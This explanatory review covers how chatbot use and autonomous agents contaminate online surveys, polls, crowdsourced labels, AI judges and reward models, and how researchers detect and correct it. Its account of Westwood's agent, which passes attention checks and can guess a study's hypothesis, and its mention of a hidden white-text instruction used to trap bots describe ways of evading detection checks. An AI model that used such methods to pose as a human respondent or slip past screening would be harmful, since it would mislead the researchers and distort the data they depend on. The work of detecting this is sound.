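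One team's work shows how much estimates of LLM use in online studies depend on the detection method. In 2025, Rilla and colleagues reported "evidently LLM-mediated responses" in up to 45% of submissions to their studies. The journal version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026), gives 45% as the share of participants in a pilot study who copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. That is weaker evidence, because people also copy text into dictionaries and notes. In the main study, the team blocked pasting and added other checks. They found that 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste, 2.7% got a low score from an automated bot check, and 1.6% (16 people) obeyed an instruction in white text that only software should have been able to read. Only two of those 16 also had a low bot-check score. The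 checks flagged mostly different people, so the kind and size of problem a researcher reported would have depended on which check they used.

### Why a click differs from a paragraph

Nearly all these estimates concern written answers. Writing a 100-word summary of a clinical trial takes a person several minutes and a chatbot a few seconds. Choosing "positive", "negative" or "neutral" for a short film review takes a worker only a few seconds, so copying the review into a chatbot would take longer. Browser agents weaken this deterrent because they can read the page and click an answer without any copying.

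Some labels take much longer to work out than to enter. A worker who compares two chatbot answers for a reward model may spend ten minutes reading and checking facts before choosing a single number. The temptation to hand the work to an AI is then closer to what it would be for a writing task. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study of survey platforms described below, found signs of AI help particularly on open-ended or difficult questions.

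AI use is also harder to detect when workers click an answer than when they type one. Prolific offers researchers a free check that looks for 15 behaviours, such as pasting and switching between browser tabs, but it works only for free-text questions. A label that a worker copied from a chatbot looks the same as one the worker chose, and only statistical patterns across many labels might reveal it. A low detection rate for multiple-choice answers may therefore mean either that few people used AI or that the researchers had no good way to detect it. The finding that about a third of workers used AI on a summarising task in 2023 can't be assumed to hold for image labels or preference comparisons.

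### What a small number of false respondents could do to a poll

Sean Westwood built a program that answers surveys by itself and, in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), tested it on *attention checks*. These are questions that a careful reader should rarely get wrong, such as an instruction to choose a particular option, and researchers use them to weed out careless people and simple bots. The program answered 20 such checks 300 times each and made 10 errors in 6,000 trials. Passing an attention check is therefore no longer good evidence that a respondent is human.

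Westwood then examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents each. He calculated that 10 to 52 false responses would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead.

Suppose 1,600 people respond to a poll, of whom 784 (49%) choose candidate A, 768 (48%) choose candidate B and 48 choose neither. A leads by 16 people. If 17 false respondents join and all choose B, B leads by 785 to 784, even though the false respondents make up just over 1% of the sample.

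However, a pollster should have called the race too close to judge both before and after the false responses arrived. The standard error of A's lead is about 2.5 percentage points, so if A's true lead among all voters is one point, roughly a third of polls of this size with no false responses will show B ahead.

Westwood also calculated that 55 to 97 false responses would move the new leader beyond the poll's margin of error. In the example, the margin for a single candidate's share is about 2.4 points, and fewer than 60 false responses would give B a lead that large. But a lead is the difference between two shares, so its margin is about twice as wide. For a statistically significant lead, B would need nearly 100 false responses, which is still only 6% of the sample.

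False responses do more lasting damage than sampling error because they needn't cancel out across polls. Westwood simulated an attack on half of a ten-poll series and found that fewer than 30 false responses in each targeted sample of 1,500 could turn a narrow lead into a statistical tie. Thirty false responses shift the lead in each targeted poll by about two points. Because only half the polls are targeted, the ten-poll average shifts by about one point, which is more than its standard error of 0.8 points.

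All of this assumes that the false respondents want the same result. If 16 agents joined the example poll to earn money and split evenly between the candidates, A would still lead by 16 people. The number of agents therefore doesn't show how much they changed a poll's result.

The attacker must also get into the sample. Westwood notes that this would require accounts on a panel and invitations to the right surveys, and that polls which recruit from lists of addresses are probably immune. Pew Research Center, for example, picks US home addresses at random, contacts them by post and doesn't let people sign themselves up. Its panel members could still ask a chatbot for help, but an outsider couldn't enrol a hundred agents.

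A survey with an open link has no such barrier. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes one that researchers launched in September 2025 and promoted partly through social media. They expected about 60 responses and received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of them. If every response after the first 32 was false, people supplied 1.4% of the data. A jump this large is easy to notice, but 17 extra responses in a poll of 1,600 would not be.

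### Looking for agents on working platforms

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms to find out how many agents take part in ordinary paid surveys. Its detector flagged 11% to 16% of responses on MTurk and at most about 1% on every other platform. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas three AI chatbots that the researchers sent through the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. The flagged responses therefore looked more like those of old scripted bots, which fill in forms without understanding them, than those of LLM agents.

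The result depends on the detector. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that, in a pilot test, the detector correctly identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. The AI surveys came from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and an agent that Prolific had built, with 25 from each. Prolific says it meant its agent to resemble Westwood's more closely than the commercial ones do.

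The detector caught the agents in all 125 surveys, 25 for each of the five agents, which is good evidence that it rarely misses them. The true miss rate could still be as high as about 2.4% for this mixture of agents and about 11% for any one of them, since 25 detections in a row are not very unlikely at an 11% miss rate. The test doesn't measure the miss rate for other kinds of agents. False alarms are less of a concern, because the detector flagged so few people on most platforms.

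Prolific created the detector and paid for the study. Two of the study's authors, including lead author Andrew Gordon, work for the company, and a third used to advise it. Westwood told Retraction Watch that he had declined an invitation to collaborate. He pointed to Prolific's financial stake in the outcome and said that nobody could verify the claims because the company had not let outside researchers use the detector. Gordon cited the pilot test as a reason for confidence in the detector.

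Prolific's interest doesn't make the count wrong, but undetected agents may have distorted the study's comparison of platforms. Platforms that recruit and manage their own respondents had better human data than marketplaces that pass on respondents from many suppliers, and the difference was several times larger than any effect of agents or AI help. However, AI chatbots had outscored people on these quality measures, so any agents that the detector missed would have counted as unusually good human respondents and made their platform look better.

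Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) ran a separate audit, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, and published their data. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in front of a research assistant. Seven were useless because agents passed them or too many people failed them. The other five caught every commercial agent given simple instructions, and only 2.4% of the people failed any of them. The best single test examined how respondents typed.

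| Respondents | Number | Failed the typing test | Failed at least one of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

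Prolific's 6.0% is 12 people, and the difference from the in-person group was not statistically significant. MTurk stands out in both this audit and Prolific's study, but its failure rate is much higher in this one. Some of the gap may come from sampling, since Gordon's team used only respondents with high approval ratings, and a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The two audits also measure different things. People at home can look up answers or paste text from a chatbot, and some of them would fail these tests without having sent an agent. The failure rates in the table therefore include some people who only had help as well as those who were replaced, so they don't estimate the share of agents.

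Better agents could have gone undetected. One designer, who knew exactly which tests were used, built an agent that passed the four it attempted. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such agents can't make money from surveys. But someone who wants to change a poll doesn't need to make money, and 17 responses at that price would cost about $106. The main obstacle for them would be getting the accounts.

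People who give bad data can also be mistaken for bots. The Association for Psychological Science describes research by Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, on MTurk accounts with a history of poor answers. When his team showed the account holders pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an aubergine, 96% gave the Indian name. The team then invited suspected bots to video interviews and met people, many of whom spoke little English and were trying to earn money from surveys meant for Americans. Most of this research predates capable agents, so it doesn't show that agents are rare now. It does show that people can give incoherent answers. Westwood's program gave coherent ones, so coherence is poor evidence of whether a respondent is human.

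MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so fewer new projects will face the highest rates of automated participation. Datasets that researchers built from it are still in use.

### The argument over Westwood's findings

Westwood's paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2025 and led to an exchange of letters. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, extended the question to online experiments. Westwood and Samuel Frederick answered with a letter, and in its title they called AI contamination of surveys "real and substantial". According to Zhang and colleagues, the letter's evidence was an audit that used typing speed and pasting to detect AI on one platform. Rothschild and colleagues then replied to all three publications. PNAS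 rejected the reply in May 2026, and they published it themselves. Gordon co-wrote the reply, and Rothschild used to advise Prolific.

They argue that the three publications do not clearly distinguish between people using AI help, agents given a survey link and agents enrolled in a panel. This seems right about the evidence. Pasting mostly reveals people who use AI to help them write, so we can infer little about autonomous agents from a high rate of pasting. Westwood's conclusion is more careful than his title, as he writes that he does "not contend that synthetic respondents dominate online survey panels".

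Rothschild and colleagues also object that Westwood never tested whether his program could survive in a panel, where it would need a credible account history and would have to avoid checks that compare many respondents at once. Litman considers this much harder. Westwood's methods support the objection. To save time, he generated the answers for his experiments without entering them into a live survey, and demonstrated the complete process separately. The 99.8% pass rate therefore measures how good the answers were, not how many agents a platform would let in. However, *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* points out that nobody has independently validated panels' defences against determined attackers.

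The disagreement about benchmarks is over what counts as a typical rate of AI use. Rothschild and colleagues say that Westwood and Frederick gave no sign of having first used known deterrents, such as asking people not to use AI, so the rate they found was probably higher than a careful researcher would see. That is a fair criticism if the rate is used to predict AI use in well-run studies. But deterrents only halved AI use in the 2023 experiment. Many existing datasets also come from projects that used no deterrents, and an audit without them is a reasonable guide to those datasets.

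Finally, they say that Westwood withheld his code and that Westwood and Frederick left out their questionnaire, sampling method and analysis. The complaint about Westwood is only partly right, because he shared the code that generates and analyses the answers. To prevent misuse, he withheld only the scripts that enter them into a survey website. Other researchers can therefore verify the attention-check result but not the full demonstration. Prolific's study also falls short of this standard, since its central measurement comes from a detector that outsiders can't examine. Zhang and colleagues' audit meets the standard better than either study because it has a human baseline and public data.

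### What researchers notice in their own data

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed AI use. That figure doesn't measure how many workers used AI or how many answers were affected, and it may be high because researchers who had seen the problem may have been keener to take the survey. Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

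Most of the 44 researchers relied on their own judgment to identify AI use. The most common clues were an AI-like writing style and suspiciously fast completion, each mentioned by 28 researchers. Only five used automated detectors. Nine had workers who volunteered that they had used AI, which is the clearest evidence but depends on the workers' honesty.

Nearly all of the 44 researchers had expected some AI use, and about three quarters of those who expected it took precautions. Five of the ten who expected it but took no precautions were unsure what to do, though the paper's summary gives the impression that half of a larger group were. Once they found suspect answers, 57% of the 44 excluded them, 27% kept them with a label and 14% kept them without special treatment (some did more than one). Many also rejected the submissions or blocked the workers. If their suspicions were wrong, they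 lost genuine answers and perhaps denied honest people their pay.

These choices can make two datasets with the same amount of AI use quite different. A user who downloads only the final file often can't tell whether anyone removed suspect answers or which clues they used to identify them.

### From prevalence to harm

The evidence on prevalence is strongest for written answers, where AI help was already common in 2023. For well-vetted panels, both audits suggest that autonomous agents were still uncommon in 2026, but one relied on a private detector and the other used small samples. Neither audit reports how often people copied ordinary multiple-choice labels from a chatbot.

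The harm from AI use depends on what the researchers wanted to learn. In the 2023 summarising experiment, AI-written summaries kept 40% of the essential keywords, compared with 31% for human ones, so someone who only needed good summaries would have benefited. But the AI-written summaries were also much more alike, and the researchers had borrowed the task from a study of how information gets lost when people summarise. Machine-written summaries would have been the wrong data for that study, even if they were better. In the 2025 keystroke study, suspected AI users outperformed other participants by up to 1.5 standard deviations. If 9% of a sample scored that much higher, they would raise its average by about 0.14 standard deviations, and a researcher might mistake the increase for human ability.

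Agents could do particular damage to experiments because they may identify the researcher's hypothesis. Westwood gave his program a well-known experiment that tests whether people are more willing to support a US military strike on a non-democracy than on a democracy. The program identified the hypothesis in more than 84% of trials. In an earlier human sample, 50% supported a strike on a non-democracy and 41% supported one on a democracy, a gap of nine points. The program's figures were 57% and 23%, a gap of 34 points.

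If 16% of a sample were automated (the upper figure for MTurk in Prolific's study), scripted bots answering at random would shrink the nine-point effect to 7.6 points, while the same number of agents like Westwood's would increase it to 13. It therefore matters that the flagged responses looked like those of old bots, which tend to hide real effects, rather than those of agents, which could exaggerate them. The size of the exaggeration varies, though, and in a second experiment, on attitudes to welfare, Westwood's program increased the effect by only three points.

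None of these studies identifies a published poll or experiment whose conclusion changed because of agents. The closest thing to a field demonstration comes from Zhang and colleagues, who ended their survey by asking how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. MTurk respondents gave an average rating of 2.33, and people tested in person gave 0.86. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed a detection test, the MTurk average fell to 1.22 and the difference was no longer statistically significant. But people who use chatbots to answer surveys probably do find it more acceptable than other people do, so some of those removed may have been people giving their honest opinion.

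## What machine-made labels do to training and evaluation

Developers use labels both to test models and to train new ones. If workers copied some of the labels from a model, tests will favour that model and similar ones, and new models trained on the labels will learn its preferences.

### Tests that contain a model's own answers

Suppose a developer grades a model against labels that people supposedly chose themselves. The model agrees with people's real judgments 80% of the time, but workers copied 30% of the labels from that same model. It always agrees with its own answers, so its measured agreement is

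0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 1.00 = 86%

If a share q of the labels is copied from a model whose true rate of agreement with people is a, the model's score rises by q(1 − a), so weak models gain most. With 30% of the labels copied, a model that agrees with people half the time would score 65%.

If the workers copied from a different model, the score could rise or fall. Suppose a task has two possible labels and both models match people's judgments 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are both right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. If their errors have a correlation of r, they agree on a fraction 0.68 + 0.32r of items.

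| Source of the copied 30% | Agreement with the copied labels | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Another model, independent errors | 68% | 76.4% |
| Another model, errors correlated at 0.5 | 84% | 81.2% |
| The tested model itself | 100% | 86% |

The copies make the tested model look better than it is once the correlation exceeds 0.375. The correlation can be well above that for leading models. When three of them compared pairs of answers, their errors correlated at 0.56.

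Contamination can also make a test rank models in the wrong order. A model with independent errors would need to agree with people 91% of the time to match the copied model's score of 86%. The test would therefore rank the copied model, which agrees with people 80% of the time, above a model with independent errors that agrees with them 90% of the time.

Some researchers disclose that their reference labels are partly machine-made. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tests AI judges of code quality against scores for 54 sets of code, 15 scored by human experts and 39 by a model calibrated on the experts' scores. The paper states that its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with that model, so readers can discount them. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat AI judges' outputs as ground truth or apply rough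 corrections.

### Annotators who see a suggestion

Labels can move towards a model's answers even when people read every item. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 crowdworkers to label quotes from community conversations. The main dataset had 200 quotes from discussions in New York about Covid and vaccination, and 20 possible themes, such as mistrust or the influence of family. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw the themes GPT-4 had picked.

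The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's themes without suggestions and 81% to 87% with them, even when the screen identified the suggestions as AI-generated. The researchers graded GPT-4 against both sets of labels using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls when themes are missed or wrongly added. GPT-4's answers were the same both times, but it scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones.

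The suggestions also changed what the conversations seemed to show. The unassisted majority applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to four quotes, while one of the assisted groups applied it to 19. A health department might draw quite different conclusions from the two counts about why people got vaccinated.

Some of the shift could be improvement, because people who have to check 20 themes will overlook some. Measuring how much would require a separate set of careful labels from people who had seen no suggestions. Routine checks would not have revealed the shift, because people with suggestions took no less time and failed comprehension questions about as often as the others. The experiment also shows that testing a model against another model's labels can make it look better than it is. Llama 3.1 scored 0.44 against the unassisted human labels but 0.62 against GPT-4's.

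People also accept wrong suggestions on factual tasks. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check carbon-emission figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to correct the mistakes they flagged made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, so label quality depended partly on who did the checking.

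Beck and colleagues also warn that shared AI suggestions can inflate agreement between annotators, just as a shared chatbot would inflate agreement between two review committees. Suppose two people each choose the correct one of two labels 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of items. If each instead adopts the AI's suggestion on a separate random 60% of items, and the AI is also right 80% of the time, they agree on about 80% of items but are no more accurate.

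### What a reward model learns from mixed labels

A reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula learns how often the labels favour one kind of answer over another. If 70% of people prefer plain answers to bulleted ones, then with enough comparisons the reward model scores plain answers higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If 30% of the labels instead come from a chatbot that always picks the bulleted answer, the share of labels favouring plain answers falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, and the reward model scores plain answers slightly lower, by 0.04. A language model trained with this reward model will tend to produce more bulleted answers.

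Random mistakes do less damage than a consistent bias. If workers accidentally reversed 30% of their labels, plain answers would still win 58% of the time and lead by 0.32 in log-odds. Random reversals shrink a preference but do not overturn it unless they affect more than half of the labels. A chatbot that consistently favors the other answers can overturn this preference by supplying 29% of the labels, the same share of copies that would reverse a 70/30 poll.

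Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested the effect of random labeling errors by reversing up to half of the labels in a public preference dataset and training reward models of two sizes on the result. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The preferred answer's average lead in reward score was more sensitive, halving with about 16% of labels reversed in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one.

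A halved lead is weak evidence of harm, because the order of the answers can stay the same. If people prefer an answer 90% of the time, reversing 16% of the labels reduces its lead from 2.2 to 1.2 by arithmetic alone. Wu's last experiment is better evidence. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the answers it scored highest. As the share of reversed labels rose, the picks got worse according to a reward model trained on the original labels. At 50%, they were no better than random. With more answers to choose from, every damaged reward model still gave its picks higher scores, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the results were steadily improving.

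The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. Reversing the 30% of labels on the closest calls nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% on the clearest cases left it largely intact. This is a concern if workers are more likely to consult a chatbot when they find a choice difficult. Copying a chatbot's answers would do less harm than Wu's reversals, though, because the chatbot's answer would sometimes match the worker's own.

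Replacing human labels with a model's predictions can also help. In *RLTHF* (2025), researchers trained a reward model on all the human labels in two datasets, then reversed the labels that conflicted with its predictions, which were 25% of one dataset and 20% of the other. Models trained on the original labels beat a baseline in 51.0% and 59.4% of comparisons, while models trained on the altered labels beat it in 55.7% and 60.2%. Because the reward model had learned from people, many of the reversals probably corrected individual slips, but they could equally have overridden a minority with a consistent view of its own. The researchers used the altered labels as ground truth for all their experiments, so their results partly measure agreement with the reward model.

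How much a model's preferences carry over to another model depends on what it contributes to the training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" models on answers written by GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5, then had both large models judge both students. They measured how far the win rate each judge gave its own student exceeded the average of the two judges' rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. This bias was 23.6%, about what would result if each judge gave its own student a 62% win rate and the other judge gave that student 38%.

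The researchers then mixed model-written answers with human-written ones, so that 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the training data came from a model. The bias grew with the model-written share, and they found no level below which it disappeared. But when GPT-4o and Gemini only chose between pairs of answers, the bias was 5.2%. A preference label gives the student much less of a judge's style to imitate than a full answer does. The bias also depends on the models involved, since GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost none towards their own students.

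Even labels made entirely by humans would not guarantee a reward model that shares human preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on different language models differ consistently in their values. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated surface features of answers, such as length, structure and jargon, and found that models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. A reward model's preference for bullet points therefore does not prove that workers copied their labels from a language model.

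### AI judges that favour similar models

Developers now use AI judges for much of the work they once relied on people to do. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), they use the judges' verdicts to compare models, train reward models and filter machine-written data. They often don't let a judge rank itself, because models tend to prefer their own answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that this precaution is not enough, because judges also favour other models that make similar mistakes.

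Their measure of similarity compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the earlier example, chance agreement was 68%, so two models that agree on 84% of items have a similarity of 0.5. The full version of the measure also uses the probability each model gives to every possible answer, and counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

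Nine judges decided whether 39 models had answered difficult exam questions correctly, without seeing the answer key. The researchers measured each model's real accuracy with multiple-choice versions of the questions. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice versions, the smaller Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%.

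Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, since models similar to a judge might score higher because they are more accurate. Similarity still correlated positively with scores for all nine judges, at 0.35 to 0.65. They note that this doesn't prove similarity raises scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without changing its abilities. A causal link is plausible, though, because a judge that would make the same mistake is likely to mark it as correct. The problem may also be growing, since among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

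### How much human labelling a judge can save

A judge can rank models that are more accurate than itself in reverse order. Suppose a judge answers 84% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and two newer models get all of those right and some of the others too. The judge marks each additional correct answer as wrong because it differs from its own, so the more accurate model gets the lower score.

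Developers can correct a judge's bias with a small number of human labels. The usual method takes the judge's average score on many items and adds a correction from the items that people also scored:

estimate = judge's average + average of (human score − judge's score)

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if the judge is no better than the model it evaluates, such corrections can at most halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision. A developer who would need 1,000 human labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with one, however many items the judge scores.

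The theorem has several conditions:

- Every score is either right or wrong.
- The judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right.
- The developer picks the items for human scoring at random.
- The method of estimation is unbiased, meaning that it gives the right answer on average.

The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's scores and the true ones. A judge can multiply the value of the human labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²). Under these conditions ρ² cannot exceed one half, so a judge can at most double that value.

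Most savings are smaller. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and the judge correctly labels 90% of the model's right answers but only 40% of its wrong ones. The judge's verdict is right on 80% of items, but ρ² is only 0.11, so the developer would still need 893 of the 1,000 human labels. In tests on two popular benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found savings of more than half only when a leading model judged a much weaker one.

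Developers can save more if judging is easier than answering, or if they train a specialised judge. A more general version of the theorem covers judges that are better than the evaluated model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the human labels can be worth up to four times as much. The limit also applies to crowdworkers who stand in for experts.

All this assumes that people produced the human labels themselves. The judge in the example would give the model 84% when its true score is 80%. Clean human labels would reveal the four-point error, but if workers had copied 30% of their labels from the judge, the copied labels would show no error. The correction would then be only 2.8 points and the estimate 81.2%, however many labels the developer collected.

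### Repeated training on model output

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models deteriorate when each generation learns from the previous one's output, and that rare kinds of content disappear first. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that developers can avoid this by keeping the original human data and adding each generation's output to it.

Suppose a model estimates an average from N human measurements with variance s², so its expected squared error is s²/N. It then generates N new values around its estimate, with the same variance, to train the next model, and each later model does the same. If each model is trained on only the latest values, every generation adds another s²/N to the error, which after ten generations is ten times the original. If each model is also trained on all earlier data, the values added in generation n have a weight of only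 1/n and contribute s²/(Nn²). The error after ten generations is then 1.55 times the original, and it can never exceed 1.65 times.

Keeping the human data protects less against a consistent bias. If every model's output is too high by the same amount, the tenth generation's estimate will be off by nine times that amount when developers discard old data and 1.9 times when they keep it. Even when they keep it, the bias continues to grow, but more slowly with each generation.

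A later paper, *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024), found that even a small amount of human data can be valuable. It studied a single round of training on eight datasets for checking claims and answering questions about a text. Ashok and May gradually replaced the human-written examples with ones from GPT-3.5. Replacing up to 90% usually made little difference, but replacing the last 10% sharply reduced performance. Including 125 human examples in a set of 5,000 reliably improved the results.

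On one dataset, it took about 17,000 extra machine-made examples to match the benefit of 200 human ones. On another, the median was only 237, so the advantage of human examples varies a lot between tasks. The researchers could detect these differences because people wrote their test questions. If machine-made examples had also been in the tests, some of the decline might have gone unnoticed.

### When machine-made labels work better

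AI labels are sometimes more accurate than the human ones they replace. In 2023, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli found that ChatGPT outperformed crowdworkers at labelling text. People can also be unreliable judges of their own choices. Wu asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI answers, then sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected and asked them why they had chosen it. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps.

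A model can learn from a less capable one and overtake it. In another experiment by Goel and colleagues, small models labelled training data for larger ones. Training raised the larger models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the small models' 79.2%. The larger models improved more when their mistakes differed from those of the small models. Independent errors make machine labels more useful for training, just as they make a crowd's average more accurate.

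Developers can also divide labeling between people and AI according to what each label is meant to measure. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) describes the first method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which the reward model learned from AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a reward model's score improved by 3.2 points when annotators could use search engines and leading language models. Those annotators also had machine help, but the developers planned it and knew which labels it had affected.

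Even when AI labels have high average accuracy, they aren't interchangeable with human ones. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found that changing the model or the wording of its instructions could change how common a concept appeared to be in a set of texts, and that standard measures of accuracy failed to detect the bias. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of AI ratings. Correcting it changed which answer was preferred in nearly half of the examples, but people found it only months after release, when they inspected the data by hand. UltraFeedback's users at least knew that the ratings came from a model. Someone who mistakes labels copied from a model for independent human judgments may use them to check that same model.

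## Methods for measuring and protecting the human part of a signal

Labelling projects rarely have an answer key to check workers' labels against, so most judge quality by agreement. Careful workers labelling the same photograph tend to agree, while careless ones give scattered answers. Workers who copy their labels from the same chatbot also agree, so agreement alone no longer identifies the careful ones.

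### How agreement can reward copying

The standard way to infer reliability from agreement comes from medicine, where several doctors may record different answers about a patient and nobody knows which is true. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated each observer's error rate in such cases. Their method starts with provisional answers, for example from the majority vote. It estimates each observer's reliability from how often they match those answers, then revises the answers by giving reliable observers more weight. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing.

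Suppose five people answer yes-or-no questions. Three work attentively and are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The other two copy a model that is right 70% of the time and errs independently of the people. The two copiers always give the same answer, so they form a majority whenever at least one attentive worker agrees with them.

| Stage | Estimated accuracy of copiers | Estimated accuracy of attentive workers |
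|---|---|---|
| Compared with the majority vote | 84% | 78% |
| After one reweighting | 88% | 72% |
| After two reweightings | 95% | 66% |
| At the end | 100% | 62% |

The method ends up treating the model's answers as the truth. The final labels are right 70% of the time, compared with 85% for a simple majority vote and 90% for the three attentive workers alone. A project that paid bonuses for estimated accuracy would pay them to the copiers.

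The method can also perform poorly on real data. When Kohli applied it to nine language models, it did worse than a majority vote on one dataset and closed about a tenth of the gap to independent judges on another. This weakness predates chatbots. KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen studied workers who shared answers to earn money without doing the work in *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing*. Song, Liu and Zhang noted in *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks* that most methods of inferring labels assume independent workers.

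Even if everyone's true accuracy were known, treating their votes as independent could still produce the wrong answer. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three judges whose error rates are known exactly, where a calculation that assumes independence gives the wrong label a probability close to 1. The paper's alternative method also estimates how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together, and it outperformed the older methods when six language models judged relevance, toxicity and summaries.

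Further reviews can also add false confidence. Suppose a label has a 70% chance of being right, and a reviewer approves 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones. If reviewers err independently, two approvals raise the chance to 95% and five raise it to 99.8%. But if a shared liking for long answers makes every reviewer approve this label whether or not it is right, the chance stays at 70% after any number of approvals. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracks the probability of a shared bias along with the probability that the label is right. When more reviews of the same kind would add nothing, its system can request a new label or send the item to an arbitrator, which helps only if the new judge doesn't have the same bias.

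### Peer prediction

*Peer prediction* scores people by how their answers relate to other people's answers when nobody knows the correct one. According to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), the original 2005 method by Miller and colleagues rewards an answer for how well it predicts a randomly chosen peer's answer. Answering honestly is then each person's best choice if everyone else is honest. But people can also coordinate on answers that contain no information and may score just as well.

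A later version, *correlated agreement*, removes the simplest way to do this. Suppose 5% of comments are toxic and attentive workers classify 90% of comments correctly. Two attentive workers agree on 82% of comments. A lazy worker who always answers "not toxic" agrees with an attentive one on 86%, so a bonus for agreement would pay the lazy worker more. Correlated agreement takes the rate at which two workers' answers match on the same comment and subtracts the rate at which they match on different comments. The lazy worker's answers match an attentive worker's 86% of the time in both cases, so the score is zero. Two attentive workers' answers match on only 76% of different comments, so their score is about 0.06.

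Copying a chatbot gets around this correction, because the chatbot's answers vary from question to question. Two copiers agree on every question, but their answers to different questions match much less often, so they score very well.

### Subtracting what a chatbot could have supplied

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapted correlated agreement so that copying earns nothing. The requester, meaning whoever commissioned the labels, does the following:

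1. Ask an AI model to label the questions, and group them by its answer.
2. For each question a worker answered, pick a random peer who answered it too. Add a point if their answers agree.
3. Pick another question from the same group that the peer answered. Subtract a point if the worker's answer to the first question matches the peer's answer to this one.
4. Average the points within each group, then combine the groups in proportion to their size.

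When a question has more than two possible answers, the method learns from the data which pairs of answers to treat as agreement. For yes-or-no questions, it can count identical answers.

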